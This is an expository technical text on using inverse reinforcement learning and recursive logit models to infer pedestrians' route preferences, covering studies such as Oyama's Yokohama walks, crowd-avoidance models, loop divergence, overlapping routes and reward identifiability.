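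Oyama's street study is the most informative here because its reward is simple enough to interpret. It uses 410 walks from a GPS survey that supplemented a large travel survey of the Tokyo region. The walks took place in the mile square around Kannai station in Yokohama, a district near the sea that is popular for strolling. In the basic model, the reward of a link depends on its length and on whether it is a crosswalk. The model also has a U-turn penalty of −10, which Oyama set in advance instead of estimating.

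The weight on length was −0.297 per 10 m and the weight on a crosswalk was −0.924, with standard errors of 0.008 and 0.075. The ratio of these weights implies that a crosswalk deters people as much as an extra 31 m of walking does, on top of the length of the crosswalk itself. If the errors in the two weights are independent, the 95% range is roughly 26 to 36 m.

These weights describe much more decisive walkers than the invented weights did. If two routes are otherwise alike, each extra 10 m makes the longer one about a quarter less likely relative to the shorter one, and an extra 100 m makes it only a twentieth as likely. Oyama's basic weights predict that, of 100 people walking from the station to the office, 24 will take route A, 75 route B and 1 route C. They also predict that B's share would rise to 95 if the city removed both crosswalks from it, which somebody could test by rebuilding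 a junction.

The crosswalk weight could reflect the wait at the lights or a dislike of being close to traffic, and the 410 walks fit both explanations. At an ordinary walking pace, 31 m takes about 25 seconds, which is a plausible wait at a red light. Quicker lights should shrink the weight if people are avoiding the wait, but should make little difference if they are avoiding traffic.

Oyama also estimated a version in which the noise scale can change with the distance left to walk, and found that choices are noisier far from the destination.

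| Noise scale | Length weight (per 10 m) | Crosswalk weight | Crosswalk as extra walking | Average log-probability of held-out walks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same everywhere | −0.297 | −0.924 | 31 m | −4.051 |
| Changes with distance to destination | −0.460 | −1.262 | 27 m | −3.971 |

The length weight in the second row is about 1.5 times the one in the first, mostly because the noise scale differs. In the second version, the noise scale is 1 at the destination and about 1.5 at a distance of 400 m. Dividing −0.460 by 1.5 gives −0.31, close to the first estimate. The value of a crosswalk in metres, which is usually what a planner wants, differs less between the two rows.

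To test prediction, Oyama repeatedly set aside a random fifth of the walks. The basic model gave a typical held-out walk a probability of 1.7%, which is better than it sounds because the model spreads its probability over every possible way through the network. Letting the noise scale vary made a typical held-out walk about 8% more probable. Keeping the noise scale the same everywhere and adding a weight for visible greenery did too, although the usual estimation procedure at first failed to produce that weight. Because the gain was almost the same whether the change concerned the planner (the noise scale) or preferences (greenery), a researcher could not tell from the gain alone which kind of change had produced it. The warning from Tran and colleagues about random splits applies to all these tests, which used the same streets.

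In Oyama's test with simulated travellers on the standard Sioux Falls network, the estimated weights were close to the true ones. The true weights were −2.0 on length and −1.5 on road capacity, and the estimates averaged −2.015 and −1.509 over ten samples of 2,400 trips.

### Crowds

Someone walking along route B may also have to swerve around a group of students at the corner. Researchers use maximum-entropy methods for this as well, but swerving is a different decision from choosing B. A route choice concerns hundreds of metres of fixed streets and buildings. Avoidance takes a few seconds within a single street segment, so a route model does not represent it. The main features in an avoidance model are other people. Because they move and may respond to the walker, the walker's best move depends on what they are about to do.

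In *Learning How Pedestrians Navigate*, Fahad, Chen and Guo studied how pedestrians avoid one another in the ATC centre in Osaka, where 49 sensors had tracked about 3.25 million pedestrians over 92 days. They chose a part of the building with few fixed obstacles. Their model divides the floor into cells, and at each moment the walker can stay put or move to one of the eight neighbouring cells. Most of the features describe other people within 5 m of the walker, such as their relative position, speed and direction. The others include how crowded the area is and how far away the goal is.

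The learned reward predicted the next move correctly in 96.6% of half a million cases. The researchers then simulated 1,500 complete tracks averaging 16.3 m in length. On average, the simulated walker was 0.40 m from the real one. Some simulations also reproduced behaviour that nobody had programmed, including one person falling in behind another, and a group splitting to let two people through and then closing again.

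It is hard to judge how good 0.40 m is. Fahad and colleagues compared the first 4.8 seconds of their tracks with published results for other algorithms and found similar errors, but they point out that the datasets differ and don't claim their method is better. Their simulated walkers were also given the real walker's final position, whereas some of the other algorithms had to predict from past movement alone. The paper doesn't compare the method with a straight line at constant speed, which I would expect to do fairly well in an area chosen for its lack of obstacles.

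In *Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Real World Unstructured Pedestrian Crowds* (2025), Chandra, Karnan and colleagues dropped the assumption that everyone in a crowd shares one reward. Each person in their model has their own weights for distance to the goal, distance to other people and the effort of changing course, so one walker can be cautious and another in a hurry. The program updates one person's weights at a time and works out how everyone would then move in response to each other. It repeats this until the average features of the simulated movements match those of the recorded movements.

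The researchers tested the model on several public datasets and on a new one, Speedway, from a busy intersection on a university campus. The table gives the average error along the track and the error at its end, in metres.

| Data | One shared reward | Separate rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Speedway | 0.40 / 0.80 | 0.26 / 0.60 |
| Average of Speedway and five public datasets | 0.50 / 1.11 | 0.23 / 0.39 |

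With the new method, the error along the track on Speedway fell by 35%. The abstract reports a more than twofold improvement on Speedway, but that improvement is in the average. Separate rewards still gave the lowest Speedway error of all the methods compared.

Speedway is also a small dataset. After cleaning the data, Chandra and colleagues had 20 individual tracks, five in each direction, which they combined in threes to make 500 cases. The three walkers in a case were not reacting to one another unless they happened to be at the intersection together. Each track also appears in 75 cases, so if the researchers randomly assigned 60% of the cases to training and 40% to testing, practically every track in the test data was also in the training data.

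Adjusting the model's noise also makes the weights harder to interpret. The model represents each person's movement as a bell curve around the best movement. The width of the curve represents the noise, and the model calculates it from how sharply the cost rises on either side. Because people mostly walk straight ahead at a steady speed, this calculation can fail. Chandra and colleagues fix this by adjusting the width with a function they chose by trial and judgement, at a slight loss of accuracy. But a weight's size has meaning only relative to the noise, so the adjustment changes what the weights mean, even if the predictions remain good.

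Some recent work uses inverse reinforcement learning to improve path prediction, with little interest in the reward itself. *Unified Pedestrian Path Prediction Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Sukup, Bighashdel and Jancura, 2026) started with an established neural network for predicting pedestrians' paths. Such networks usually learn by supervised training, which corrects their predictions towards the recorded positions. The researchers recast the task as a series of decisions, in which each state includes the positions already predicted, and accuracy improved on every benchmark they chose. The work is intended for self-driving cars and driver-assistance systems, which benefit from better predictions whether or not the reward reflects what pedestrians want.

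### What neural networks add to the reward, and what they cost

A weighted sum gives each feature the same effect everywhere. In Oyama's basic model, a crosswalk lowers a route's reward by 0.924 whether it is on a quiet lane or a six-lane road. A researcher who suspects a difference can add a feature for crosswalks on wide roads, but a neural network can learn such combinations from the data without anyone specifying them. The model in *A deep inverse reinforcement learning approach to route choice modeling*, for example, has rewards that depend on context. Fahad and colleagues used a network for pedestrians in crowds because they thought the reward too complicated to write by hand. In a crowd, someone approaching on the left matters in a different way from someone walking alongside on the left.

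During training, the program still compares how often people visited each place with how often the model predicts they would. It passes the difference back through the network to adjust the network's internal numbers, whereas the simpler method adjusts the weights directly. The training objective is no longer guaranteed to have a single peak, so two runs from different starting points may end with different rewards, even if both predict well.

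The larger drawback is that the network is harder to interpret. Fahad and colleagues had 75 input features, so a weighted sum would have had 75 weights. Their network has hidden layers of 4,096 and 2,048 units, which makes about 8.7 million adjustable numbers, none of which is the weight on being close to a stranger. A researcher can still remove a crosswalk from the input, measure how much the reward rises, and work out how many metres would cancel the rise. But the answer may be 15 m on one street and 60 m on the next, and it may be unreliable for combinations of features that were rare in the training data.

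*Analyzing sequential activity and travel decisions with interpretable deep inverse reinforcement learning* (2025) addresses this problem for whole days of activities, using a travel survey. It uses the learned choice probabilities to identify which factors matter in decisions and how they vary between social groups, and the learned reward to estimate how much people gain from particular sequences of activities. This makes the network's reward interpretable, but if the reward reflects people's habits and mistakes as well as their preferences, the interpretation will too.

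Another way to improve the fit is to give each street its own cost. Ratliff and colleagues tried this for taxis, adding a cost for each road segment to the costs based on features such as length and speed limit. Their basic model's accuracy in predicting the next turn rose from 88.8% to 89.9%. A street's own cost may well reflect something real that nobody measured, like a bad smell or a good view, but it can't be applied to a street that doesn't exist yet.

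The Google Maps study, which used 360 million parameters, shows how far the method can scale. It covered cars and two-wheelers such as mopeds, but not walking. Computation at that scale can handle a pedestrian street network, but recorded walks with known purposes are much harder to obtain.

### Prediction, and very little recovery

Nearly all of these results are about predicting walks in the place where the training data came from. The intersection study also tests transfer to another place. The direct evidence that the method recovers the weights themselves is Oyama's simulation, in which the travellers chose exactly as the method assumes. The Yokohama estimates have sensible signs and small standard errors, but standard errors measure how much the estimates would vary with a different sample of walks and don't account for the possibility that the model of the walkers is wrong.

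Better predictions would not necessarily show that a model has pedestrians' preferences right. *Predicting pedestrian flow along city streets* (Sevtsuk and Kalvo, 2021) compared several models, none of which used inverse reinforcement learning, with the numbers of pedestrians observed on streets. The most accurate model spread people over many routes according to several features of each route. A model that spread them according to distance alone was only marginally worse on average. Sending everyone along the single best route did significantly worse, whether "best" meant shortest or highest in utility. Allowing for variety in people's routes was therefore much more important for predicting flows than knowing what people like besides a short walk, and a model could get the weight on trees badly wrong, for example, and still predict flows quite well.

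A few researchers want to learn the motives themselves. In *Safety or efficiency?*, Ye, Zheng and colleagues use inverse reinforcement learning to estimate what motivates intoxicated pedestrians when they cross a road. This is difficult because alcohol affects judgement as well as desire. A drunk man who steps out in front of a car may care less about safety than he does when sober, or he may care just as much and have misjudged the car's speed. A method that assumes soft optimality could give safety a low weight in both cases.

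## Which routes does the model suppose a walker weighs?

The example of the hundred walks had only the three routes listed in its table. On a real map, the maximum-entropy model gives some probability to every sequence of streets that ends at the destination, including one that first goes round the block twice. *A link based network route choice model with unrestricted choice set* (Fosgerau, Frejinger and Karlstrom, 2013) showed that recursive logit is equivalent to a single choice among infinitely many routes.

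Including every route is convenient, because the corner-by-corner calculation adds up all the routes at once and leaving some out takes extra work. But it also assumes that the walker rules no route out, and that every extra route to the office makes her better off, however closely it resembles the ones she already had. Tran and colleagues insist that the treatment of loops and the independence of the random terms are modelling assumptions, not implementation details.

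### Loops

Suppose that a street on the way to the office has reward $r$, and that a walker can go to the end of it, come back and set off again. Each extra trip there and back adds $2r$ to the route's reward and so multiplies its exponential by $e^{2r}$. Relative to the direct route, all the versions together count for

$$1 + e^{2r} + e^{4r} + \dots = \frac{1}{1-e^{2r}},$$

which is finite only if $r$ is negative. At −1 per 100 m, a bare 100 m street gives 1.16. With greenery at +0.5, a green one has a reward of −0.5 and gives 1.58, so more than a third of the people who use it should turn back at least once. If the greenery weight is above +1, every lap makes the route better and the sum is infinite. The formula on the right still returns a number, but a negative one, so a program that solves the linear equations without checking can report a negative total for a sum of positive terms.

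Ziebart and colleagues noted in 2008 that giving every street a negative reward does not always make the sum over routes finite. On a regular grid with four exits at every corner and no penalty for turning back, there are $4^n$ ways to walk $n$ streets. If each street has reward $r$, the exponentials of these walks' total rewards add up to $(4e^r)^n$. Only some of the walks end at the destination, but on a large grid there are enough of them that the sum over all lengths is finite only if $e^r$ is below one quarter, which means $r$ is below about −1.39. (On a finite grid the limit is slightly higher, because streets run out at the edge.) At the limit, the model's walker takes each of the four streets with equal probability, regardless of her destination.

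Real pedestrians are fairly close to this limit. With the basic weight of −0.297 per 10 m that Oyama estimated in Yokohama, a street must be 47 m long for its reward to reach −1.39. On a grid of shorter blocks, the sum would be infinite. A large penalty on U-turns leaves three practical exits per corner and lowers the required length to 37 m, which helps to explain why researchers so often add such a penalty without estimating it.

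For a general map, the exponentiated rewards form a matrix $M$, with a row and a column for every corner except the destination and a zero wherever no street connects two corners. Each entry of $M^n$ sums the exponentiated total rewards of all $n$-street walks from one corner to another. The total $I + M + M^2 + \dots$ is finite exactly when the *spectral radius* of $M$, the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues, is below 1. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) proves this and gives an intuition for it. Longer routes are more numerous, but each is less probable, and the sum is finite if the probability per route falls faster than the number of routes grows. A quick check is to add up the exponentiated rewards of the streets leaving each corner. If every total is below 1, the condition holds, though it can also hold when some totals are not.

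When the sum is far from diverging, loops get little probability. In Zimmermann and Frejinger's example network of four corners, 3% of travellers go round a loop at least once and 0.09% twice or more. They consider this unrealistic but harmless. That is probably true for drivers, and the Google Maps researchers removed trips with loops from their data. Removing them would be a poor idea for pedestrians, because a person's choice to circle a park with a dog is good evidence about whether they like the park.

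### The greenery weight in Yokohama

Oyama encountered the infinite sum when adding greenery to the model of the 410 Yokohama walks. The new feature equaled a link's length if the link had visible plants or trees or ran beside a park, and zero otherwise. Oyama tried the usual estimation from 41 sets of starting weights, and it failed every time.

The estimation can fail even when the true weights give a finite sum. In a simulation where the travellers' weights were −2.5 on length and +2.0 on road capacity, the sum was finite at those values, but the estimation failed on all ten samples because the search tried other weights along the way for which the sum was infinite. It succeeded when it started from −4 and +3. The Google Maps study proves that the weights with a finite sum form a convex set, so if the starting weights and the answer both give a finite sum, every point on the straight line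 between them does too. In principle, a search that shortened its steps whenever the sum became infinite should therefore reach the answer from such a start.

*Equilibrium-Constrained Estimation of Recursive Logit Choice Models* (2025) examines another way to avoid the problem, which requires the value of each corner to be at least the log-sum in the soft Bellman equation, instead of equal to it. Without a further assumption, the best solution can then contain values that do not belong to any recursive logit model.

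Oyama's solution was a *prism constraint*, which caps the number of street choices in a walk. At each corner, the walker may take only streets from which she can still reach the destination with the choices she has left. On a diagram of position against choices made, the places she can reach form a prism. The cap makes the number of routes finite, so the sum over them is finite too, whatever the weights. The value of a corner depends on how many choices remain, and a walker who has used most of them heads more directly for the destination.

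Oyama capped the number of choices separately for each destination, at 1.34 times the fewest needed to get there, or higher if a recorded walk required it. Three quarters of the walks were within that multiple. With the caps, the estimation worked from any starting values. In the simulation it recovered averages of −2.48 and +1.98, and in Yokohama it gave greenery a weight of +0.049 per 10 m. Oyama then used these estimates as starting values for the original, uncapped model. This allowed that model to produce an estimate too, +0.054.

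| Cap, as a multiple of the fewest choices | Length (per 10 m) | Crosswalk | Greenery (per 10 m) | Crosswalk as extra walking | Discount on green streets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | −0.265 | −0.785 | +0.049 | 30 m | 18% |
| 1.34 | −0.266 | −0.791 | +0.049 | 30 m | 18% |
| 2.00 | −0.284 | −0.817 | +0.052 | 29 m | 18% |
| No cap | −0.318 | −0.936 | +0.054 | 29 m | 17% |

The last column is the greenery weight divided by the length weight. A green street still has a negative reward, but 100 m of it deters people only about as much as 82 m of bare street, a discount of about 18%. Given the standard error of the greenery weight, the discount without a cap could be anywhere from about 8% to 26%. Part of it may be due to the streets being quiet or wide, if Yokohama's green streets are.

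The cap changes the size of the weights much more than their ratios. From the tightest cap to none, the length weight grows by a fifth, while the value of a crosswalk in metres and the discount on greenery hardly change. Oyama attributes this to the extra detours and loops that a looser cap allows. Nobody took them, so the model has to penalize walking more heavily to keep their probability low. The cap therefore matters less to a planner estimating how far people will walk for trees than to someone estimating how random their choices are. But the estimates still depend on a cap that the researcher chose, so even unlimited data would not bring them to the weights of the uncapped model.

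The cap also improved prediction, making a typical held-out walk about a third more probable in the basic model. Adding greenery to the uncapped model made such a walk 8% more probable. This comparison favors the cap, because Oyama had set it using all 410 walks, including the held-out ones. When Oyama set it from the training walks alone, with the multiple of 1.34 and a minimum of ten choices, a fifth of the held-out walks fell outside it. The model then gives those walks zero probability, so its log-loss is infinite. A minimum of 40 choices included every held-out walk, although looser caps generally fit the data less well.

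### Routes that overlap

Overlapping routes raise a different difficulty. In a figure by Ziebart and colleagues, three routes are equally good, but routes 1 and 2 share their first stretch, while route 3 is separate. Maximum entropy gives each route a probability of one third. The step-by-step model uses only the best route beyond each turn, so it gives route 3 a probability of 50% and routes 1 and 2 25% each.

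Machine-learning researchers call the second answer *label bias*. A route competes only with the alternatives at its own corners, so one with few forks gets extra probability unrelated to its features. Suppose that routes 1 and 2 each have a reward of −3.9 and route 3 has −4. The step-by-step model gives 26% to each of routes 1 and 2 and 47% to route 3, so a navigation app that recommended the most likely route would recommend the worst one.

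Mai, Fosgerau and Frejinger (2015), in *A nested recursive logit model for route choice analysis*, use almost the same figure to make the opposite complaint. In their version, the two overlapping routes separate just before the destination. They expect half the travellers to go each way at the start, and object to the model that gives each of the three routes a third of the travellers.

If two equally good streets lead to the office, the model predicts that half the walkers will take each. If someone then redraws one of the streets on the map as two separate pavements, the model has three routes and predicts that two thirds of the walkers will take the redrawn street, although only the map has changed.

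Ziebart and colleagues wanted no preference between routes beyond what the measured features imply, so routes with equal rewards had to be equally likely. Transport researchers disagree because they also consider what nobody measured. If the shared stretch smells of drains, routes 1 and 2 are both worse, and if it passes a friend's house, both are better. Having two nearly identical routes therefore gives a walker hardly any more chance of finding a good one than having either alone. On this view, the split should be 50–25–25 if routes 1 and 2 differ in almost nothing that sways people, and a third each only if they differ a great deal.

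The extra probability comes from the fork itself. In the soft Bellman equation, a corner with two ways on, each worth $v$, is worth $v + \log 2$. With Oyama's basic weights, the added $\log 2$ is equivalent to 23 m less walking. Knies, Lorca and Melo (2020) point out in *A Recursive Logit Model with Choice Aversion* that the standard model therefore gives travellers an intrinsic preference for having more options.

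This can distort the estimated weights. Suppose a map shows a park as five parallel paths, next to a single street with the same reward as each path. The model predicts that five walkers in six will cross the park. If people treat the paths as one option and only half of them go that way, the estimation has to lower the reward of each path by $\log 5$, equivalent to 54 m of extra walking. Much of that reduction could come from a lower weight on greenery, which would make walkers who like trees appear indifferent to them.

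#### Letting the noise vary

*Nested recursive logit*, the remedy that Mai, Fosgerau and Frejinger propose, gives each link its own noise scale. If the scale is $\mu$ at the fork where routes 1 and 2 separate, and 1 at the start, the fork is worth $v + \mu\log 2$ and route 3 has probability

$$P_3 = \frac{1}{1 + 2^{\mu}} .$$

This is a third when $\mu = 1$, 41% when $\mu = 0.5$, and approaches a half as $\mu$ approaches zero. The walker can still choose the better of the two remaining routes at the fork, but having that choice adds less to the value of reaching the fork.

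The remedy also changes what happens when a street closes. In the standard model, the ratio between the probabilities of two routes never depends on what other routes exist, so if one route closes, all the others gain by the same proportion. Mai and colleagues give an example with six routes in two groups of three. Under the remedy, removing the most popular route makes the other two in its group 151% more likely and the three in the other group 93% more likely. This uneven gain is more plausible, because people who lose their usual route mostly look for a similar one.

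On a real road network, the nested model fitted and predicted significantly better than recursive logit, but it takes much longer to estimate. Zimmermann and Frejinger list a study of cyclists on 42,384 links in which estimation took one hour with recursive logit and 336 hours with the nested version. Oyama's Yokohama model in which the noise falls towards the destination is also nested. It implies a 16% discount on green streets without the prism constraint and 17% with it. This estimate therefore does not depend much on either the routes allowed or this particular pattern of noise.

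However, nesting works in only one direction. On the way back from the office, routes 1, 2 and 3 all separate at the first corner, and routes 1 and 2 join up later. There is no later fork at which to reduce the noise, so the nested formula gives each route a probability of one third. The same three routes thus have different probabilities on the way to the office and on the way back, which was one of Ziebart and colleagues' objections to the step-by-step model. Tran and colleagues describe a flow-based approach that avoids this. It divides the walkers among the streets directly, with a penalty for concentrating them on one route. If the reward and the penalty on each street are the same in both directions, the predicted flows are also the same.

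*Generalized Maximum Causal Entropy for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Mai, Chan and Jaillet, 2019) derives the nested formulas from a machine-learning method. The method maximises an entropy in which the randomness at some corners counts for more than at others, so a corner where two similar routes separate can have a low weight. On a street map, the resulting probabilities are the same as in nested recursive logit.

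They tested the model on 1,832 taxi trips, holding out a fifth for the test. Under their model, a typical test trip was about 12% more probable than under the standard model. When they kept the learned rewards but set all the noise scales back to 1, the typical trip became about 12% less probable than under the standard model with its own rewards. The rewards had been fitted together with the noise scales and did not work as well without them. Anyone who uses published weights from a nested model in an ordinary one will have the same problem.

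Knies and colleagues instead subtract a penalty of $\kappa \log n$ at a corner with $n$ exits, where $\kappa$ measures how much travellers dislike choosing. Closing a side street can then make a route more attractive, and opening one can leave people worse off even without congestion. The researchers estimated $\kappa$ from GPS traffic data and concluded that travellers experience choice overload. But in the three-route figure, a penalty of $\kappa$ gives the same probabilities as a noise scale of $\mu = 1-\kappa$ at the fork, so a positive $\kappa$ could mean either that people dislike choosing or that the routes beyond the fork are much alike.

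The disagreement may not matter much for predicting the single most likely route. The Google Maps researchers built a model that accounts for all routes for a fixed number of streets and only the best route after that. It becomes the step-by-step model when that number is one and maximum entropy when there is no limit. With the researchers' best reward function, the step-by-step model predicted 49.9% of car trips exactly, maximum entropy 50.1% and a version in between 50.3%.

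### Routes that the walker never considered

Most people could name only a few routes from the station to the office. Transport researchers used to account for this by generating a short list of plausible routes for each trip and estimating the weights as if the traveller had chosen from that list. Tran and colleagues note that these lists are guesses, because nobody observes which routes a traveller considered.

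Leaving routes off the list can reverse the sign of an estimated preference. Zimmermann and Frejinger simulated travellers on a network with 15 routes, with a true weight of −2.00 on travel time. When the list held only the five best routes, plus the one the traveller had taken, the estimate was +3.35, which would mean that travellers preferred longer trips. With eight routes it was +2.00. Recursive logit, which considers all 15, gave −2.15, within the margin of error of the true value. The short lists failed because a route outside the initial list was added only for travellers who had taken it, so everyone who appeared to have that option chose it.

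They then simulated travellers who actually ignored the three worst routes. Recursive logit still gave −2.04, which suggests that including routes nobody considers is harmless. But this was an easy test, because under the true weights only about one traveller in 300 would have taken those routes anyway.

When some walkers don't know about a good route, the fitted weights can understate how much they like its features. Take the hundred walks with weights of −1 on 100 m of length, −0.5 on a crosswalk and +0.5 on 100 m of greenery, and suppose that half the walkers have never heard of route C. Its share falls from 45% to 23%. If the researcher keeps the first two weights and assumes that everyone knows all three routes, the greenery weight comes out at +0.15 instead of +0.5. The model would also wrongly predict that a signpost to route C would not change walkers' choices.

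The evidence on how many routes people consider is mostly indirect. The success of Oyama's cap suggests that pedestrians give little thought to long detours, although a cap would also help if they considered such routes and disliked them more than the model allows. But a short list misses many of the routes people take. The Google Maps researchers decided not to limit the choice to the five or so routes that their service suggests, because people often took a route that was not among them. In Yokohama, a quarter of the walks used at least a third more street choices than necessary, and one used 3.75 times as many.

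Some researchers have tried to estimate what travellers know. Oyama mentions a study of route choice in Tokyo that lowered the reward of streets with little recorded traffic, assuming that fewer people know about them. That may well be true of many back streets, but a street can also have little traffic because people know it and dislike it.

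## Which rewards can the routes not tell apart, even if walkers fit the model?

Suppose everybody knows all three routes from the station to the office and chooses among them exactly as soft optimality assumes. Suppose also that the researcher has recorded a hundred million walks instead of a hundred, with the same shares of 20% for A, 50% for B and 30% for C. She still can't work out the three weights. The reward is not *identifiable* from walks between this one station and this one office, which means that even unlimited data of this kind would not single it out.

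### Two comparisons for three weights

Under soft optimality, the logarithm of the ratio between two routes' shares equals the difference between their rewards. Comparing B with A, and then C with A, gives

$$-\theta_L + 2\theta_X = \log\frac{0.5}{0.2} = 0.92, \qquad \theta_L + 3\theta_G = \log\frac{0.3}{0.2} = 0.41 .$$

Comparing C with B gives no new information, because the resulting equation is the second minus the first. The researcher can therefore pick any weight on length and solve for the other two weights.

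| Length (100 m) | Crosswalk | Greenery (100 m) | Crosswalk as extra walking |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.04 | +0.47 | 4 m |
| −3 | −1.04 | +1.14 | 35 m |
| +1 | +0.96 | −0.20 | – |

Each row predicts exactly 20%, 50% and 30%. The rows differ by multiples of the weights −1, −1/2 and +1/3, which made the three routes tie under exact optimisation. Adding a multiple of these weights changes every route's reward by the same amount, so the predicted shares stay the same. In the last row, people enjoy distance and crossings and dislike trees. A real map would rule that row out, because the sum over routes with loops would be infinite, but the first two would still be indistinguishable.

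If the city removes both crosswalks from B, the first of those two rows predicts that B's share will rise from 50% to 52%, and the second predicts a rise to 89%.

Data from a second trip can determine the weights. Suppose two streets without greenery or crosswalks lead from a school to a library, one 200 m long and the other 300 m. Only the weight on length affects this choice. The weights in the first row predict that 73% of people will take the shorter street, and those in the second predict 95%. If 82% take it, the weight on length is −1.52, and the equations from the station trip then give −0.30 for a crosswalk and +0.64 for greenery.

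But the second trip has to involve a different trade-off. If the library's two streets differed by 50 m and one crosswalk, the trade-off would be the same as between A and B at half the size, and every row of the table would predict that 61% of people take the shorter street. In general, to determine the weights, the researcher subtracts the feature totals of routes that share an origin and a destination, and needs as many independent differences as there are weights.

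### Why only ratios carry meaning

The routes also don't determine the overall size of the weights. With a noise scale $\mu$, the probability of a route is proportional to $e^{R/\mu}$. Doubling both $\mu$ and every weight leaves $R/\mu$ unchanged, so the probability of every route stays the same on every map. More trips can't separate the size of the weights from the noise scale, so researchers set $\mu$ to 1 by convention, as Oyama did in the basic model.

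Soft optimality does rule out the all-zero reward, which now predicts that a third of people will take each of the three routes, contrary to the counts. Amin and Singh's *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) also lists rescaling among the ambiguities of exact optimisation. Under soft optimality, rescaling the weights leaves the predictions unchanged only if the noise is rescaled by the same factor.

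The ratio of two weights doesn't depend on $\mu$, so it is safer to report than the weights themselves. Oyama's uncapped and capped models are fitted to the same 410 walks. Without greenery, the weight on length is −0.297 per 10 m in the uncapped model and −0.245 in the capped one. The standard errors are small enough that someone comparing only these weights might think they came from different walkers, who minded distance less in the second case. The crosswalk weight shrinks in almost the same proportion, so a crosswalk is equivalent to 31.1 m of walking in one model and 31.6 m in the other.

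Comparing groups requires the same care. If tourists' weights are half the size of residents', tourists may care half as much about everything, or they may care equally and choose twice as noisily. But if a crosswalk is equivalent to 60 m of walking for tourists and 30 m for residents, the two groups differ in the trade-offs they are willing to make, however noisy their choices are.

### A dislike that leaves no trace

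Now give the researcher unlimited walks between every pair of corners in the city, and let each street have its own reward in each direction instead of a sum of features. One might expect this to settle everything except the scale. It doesn't. Attach any number $\Phi(i)$ to each corner $i$, and change the reward for walking from $i$ to $j$ to

$$r'_{ij} = r_{ij} + \Phi(j) - \Phi(i).$$

This change is called *potential shaping*, and Ng, Harada and Russell described it in 1999. On a route from $o$ through $a$ and $b$ to $d$, the added terms are

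$$[\Phi(a)-\Phi(o)] + [\Phi(b)-\Phi(a)] + [\Phi(d)-\Phi(b)] = \Phi(d) - \Phi(o).$$

The values of $\Phi$ at the corners in between cancel, so every route from $o$ to $d$ gains the same constant, $\Phi(d)-\Phi(o)$. The numerator and the partition function are both multiplied by $e^{\Phi(d)-\Phi(o)}$, which leaves the route probabilities unchanged. A trip between two other corners has a different constant, but it cancels in the same way, so data on more trips can't remove the ambiguity.

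Suppose people dislike climbing, at −0.05 per metre, and enjoy descending, at +0.05 per metre. The potential of a corner is then −0.05 times its height. If the office is 30 m above the station, height contributes a total of −1.5 to every route between them, whether the route rises steadily or goes over a hill. Even a strong dislike of climbing would therefore not affect which route people take, as long as they enjoy descending equally.

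Hills affect route choice if a metre of ascent deters walkers more than a metre of descent attracts them. Between two given corners, total ascent minus total descent is fixed, so a route with 10 m more ascent than another also has 10 m more descent. If $u$ is the weight on a metre of ascent and $w$ the weight on a metre of descent, the choice therefore depends only on $u + w$. Weights of −0.08 and +0.02 predict the same walks as −0.03 and −0.03, so route data alone can't show how much people mind going up and how much they mind coming down.

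The preference matters again when people choose where to go. Suppose two cafés are equally good and equally far away, but one is 30 m higher. With the weights of −0.05 and +0.05, 18% of people choose the higher café.

#### What a restriction on the reward can settle

Shaping and scale are the only ambiguities left if the map is connected, the walks cover every trip and the rewards are otherwise free. If two sets of rewards predict the same choices for every trip, the differences between them must add up to the same total along every route between two corners. Since the model also allows a walker to add a loop to any route, the differences must add up to zero round every loop. Numbers with that property are always differences of some potential. In the Yokohama network, a researcher who gave each of the 2,398 links its own reward would have 723 numbers that no walks could determine, one for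 each of the 724 nodes except the first. (Adding the same number to every $\Phi(i)$ changes nothing.)

One simple restriction removes them all. Require a street to have the same reward in both directions, and suppose that people can walk every street both ways. A shaped reward satisfies the requirement only if

$$\Phi(j)-\Phi(i) = \Phi(i)-\Phi(j),$$

so neighbouring corners must have equal potentials. On a connected map, all the potentials are then equal and the added terms are zero.

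With this restriction, the researcher can even calculate a street's reward directly. For walkers with the same destination, the soft Bellman equation gives $\log P(j\mid i) = r_{ij} + V(j) - V(i)$. Adding the same equation for the opposite direction makes the values cancel:

$$\log P(j\mid i) + \log P(i\mid j) = r_{ij} + r_{ji}.$$

If 45% of the people at one end of a street walk along it and 30% of the people at the other end walk along it the other way, the rewards for the two directions add up to $\log(0.45 \times 0.30) = -2.0$. If the reward must be the same in both directions, each is −1. Otherwise, they could be −1.5 and −0.5.

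Features such as length, crosswalks and greenery impose this restriction implicitly, because they are the same in both directions along a street. For a weighted sum of features, the general condition is that no combination of them adds up to zero around every loop. Net climbing alone fails this condition, as do ascent and descent together.

So the choice of features does much to determine which reward is inferred, and the researcher cannot confirm from the walks that the choice was right. If people dislike net climbing, a reward that is equal in both directions still fits every walk perfectly, and the researcher will get a single answer with no warning that another reward fits equally well.

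#### Does it matter for predictions?

Potential shaping does not affect the model's predictions after some changes to the streets. On the map where A and C share their first street, with weights of −1, −0.5 and +0.5, setting $\Phi = V$ turns each street's reward into the logarithm of the probability of taking that street. Rawat and Rust used this reward to show that a perfect fit proves little. If the city closes the rest of route A, the original and shaped rewards predict the same split between B and C, because the potentials still cancel on the remaining routes.

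But if the crosswalks are removed from B, the original weights predict that its share will rise from 27% to 51%, while the logarithmic reward, which has no separate term for crosswalks, predicts that it will stay at 27%.

Rawat and Rust warn that shaped rewards lead to different behaviour when the consequences of actions change. An ordinary street closure removes an option but does not change where the other streets lead, so predictions of how walkers will respond don't depend on which shaped reward is used. For the same reason, comparing routes before and after a closure can't reveal the potentials.

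### What the general theorems require

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved a general version for people whose planner is soft-optimal and who discount the future. Discounting means that a reward $t$ steps ahead counts for $\gamma^t$ of its full size, with $\gamma$ below 1. The researcher knows $\gamma$, the noise scale $\lambda$ and the exact probability $\pi(a\mid s)$ of every action $a$ in every state $s$. For any function $v$ of the states, exactly one reward produces those probabilities and has $v$ as its value:

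$$r(s,a) = \lambda\log\pi(a\mid s) + v(s) - \gamma\sum_{s'} \mathcal T(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s').$$

Here $\mathcal T(s'\mid s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. With $n$ states and $k$ actions in each, there are $nk$ rewards to find. The action probabilities in each state sum to one, so they supply only $n(k-1)$ independent numbers, which leaves one free number for every state.

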